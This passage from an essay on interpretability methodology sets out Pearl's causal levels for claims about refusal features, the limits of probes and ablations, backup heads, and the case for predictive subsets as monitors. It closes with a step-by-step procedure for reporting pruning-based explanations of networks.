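Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the evidence they need, using three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They illustrate the levels with a model that refuses harmful requests:

1. An association, such as a probe that predicts refusal, shows that one can decode refusal from a layer.
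2. An intervention shows that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, at least on the prompts tested.
3. A counterfactual claim says that for one particular prompt, a specific change would have made the model refuse.

A sparse probe, however few units it has, shows only that those units carry information about a feature, which doesn't establish that the model uses it. Ablation and injection can show that the units affect the model's behaviour, but neither shows that the subset is the only route to that behaviour.

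In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That estimate depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which they treat as potentially causal but many researchers use more loosely. They present the result as a sign of unsettled terminology, not of unreliable findings.

They place necessity on the third level, because it concerns what would have happened on a given input without the subset. This is less of an obstacle in a neural network than in medicine, because an analyst can run the same prompt with and without the ablation, but nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder. If backup heads can change their outputs in response to the ablation, the three main heads in GPT-2 Small look almost unnecessary. Gong and colleagues identified backup heads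 and froze them at their normal outputs. Ablating the main heads then reduced the margin sharply.

Hu and colleagues want anyone who shows that ablating a unit matters to also explain what the unit does and how it depends on other units. They cite an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced the area in both halves, it didn't recover before the movement was due. The researchers needed both experiments to reveal this arrangement, which resembles the min(1, a + b) example except that the intact half also helps restore the silenced one.

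### When a sufficient subset is enough

Some people select units to make predictions rather than to explain a network. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who needs to know which brain tissue performs a function, with the designer of a device that lets paralysed patients communicate, who mainly needs accurate decoding. Someone building a monitor for harmful requests is more like the designer. If five units predict such requests reliably, it may not matter whether the model uses those five or a hundred others.

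Neel Nanda and colleagues argued similarly in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability work by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to other situations, and that predicting when it will requires knowing what the method found. They cite SAE probes that failed when the texts changed.

That is a good reason to test monitors on new kinds of text, but not to require causal evidence for them. A unit can be a reliable indicator even if the network ignores it, and a unit that the network uses can become unreliable in another language, as the latent for "living room" might. Joshi and colleagues say that classification needs a weaker guarantee than steering or editing a model. To edit a model, an analyst has to know which individual units to change, and a predictive subset doesn't identify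 them.

The smallest sufficient subset may also be a poor choice for a monitor. If ten features carry noisy copies of the same warning signal, using all ten reduces the noise, and the monitor keeps working if a model update changes one of them. A shorter list is easier to read but lacks this protection.

### A procedure for reporting

An analyst who wants to use pruning to explain a network can keep the claims in line with the evidence by following these steps:

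1. **State which meaning of redundancy applies.** The units may have the same activations, write the same direction, have the same effect on the output, or be dispensable given the others. The statement should name the inputs, and for dispensability also the label.
2. **Keep the group memberships.** Publish every cluster with its representative, the cut-off, the linkage rule and whether the method ignored signs. Without the memberships, nobody can ablate the groups later.
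3. **Repeat the selection.** Refit on random halves of the data, keeping each document's tokens together, and count how often the regression selects each cluster, not just each unit. Compare the subset's accuracy with that of random subsets of the same size. Knockoffs can help limit false discoveries, but they also test only prediction.
4. **Test the merges by swapping.** Replace all the discarded members at once, and include inputs on which they differ most from their representatives. If the swap changes the output, split the group or keep more of its members. The observational tests from the previous section can suggest which groups to check first.
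5. **Ablate by group.** Compare the effect of each whole group with the effects of its members and with a control of the same size. Use more than one ablation value. If a group seems not to matter, search for backups outside it before concluding that the network doesn't use it. For SAE latents, first check that they fire when the feature is present, which takes very little computation.
6. **Match the wording to the test.** High accuracy on new data supports "a probe on these five units predicts sentiment in film reviews about as well as a probe on all of them". A successful swap supports "the representative can stand in for the other members' activations on these texts". A group ablation supports "the model's predictions on French text depend on this group". To call the group "the mechanism", the analyst also needs evidence about what its members do and a search for other routes to the same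 output.
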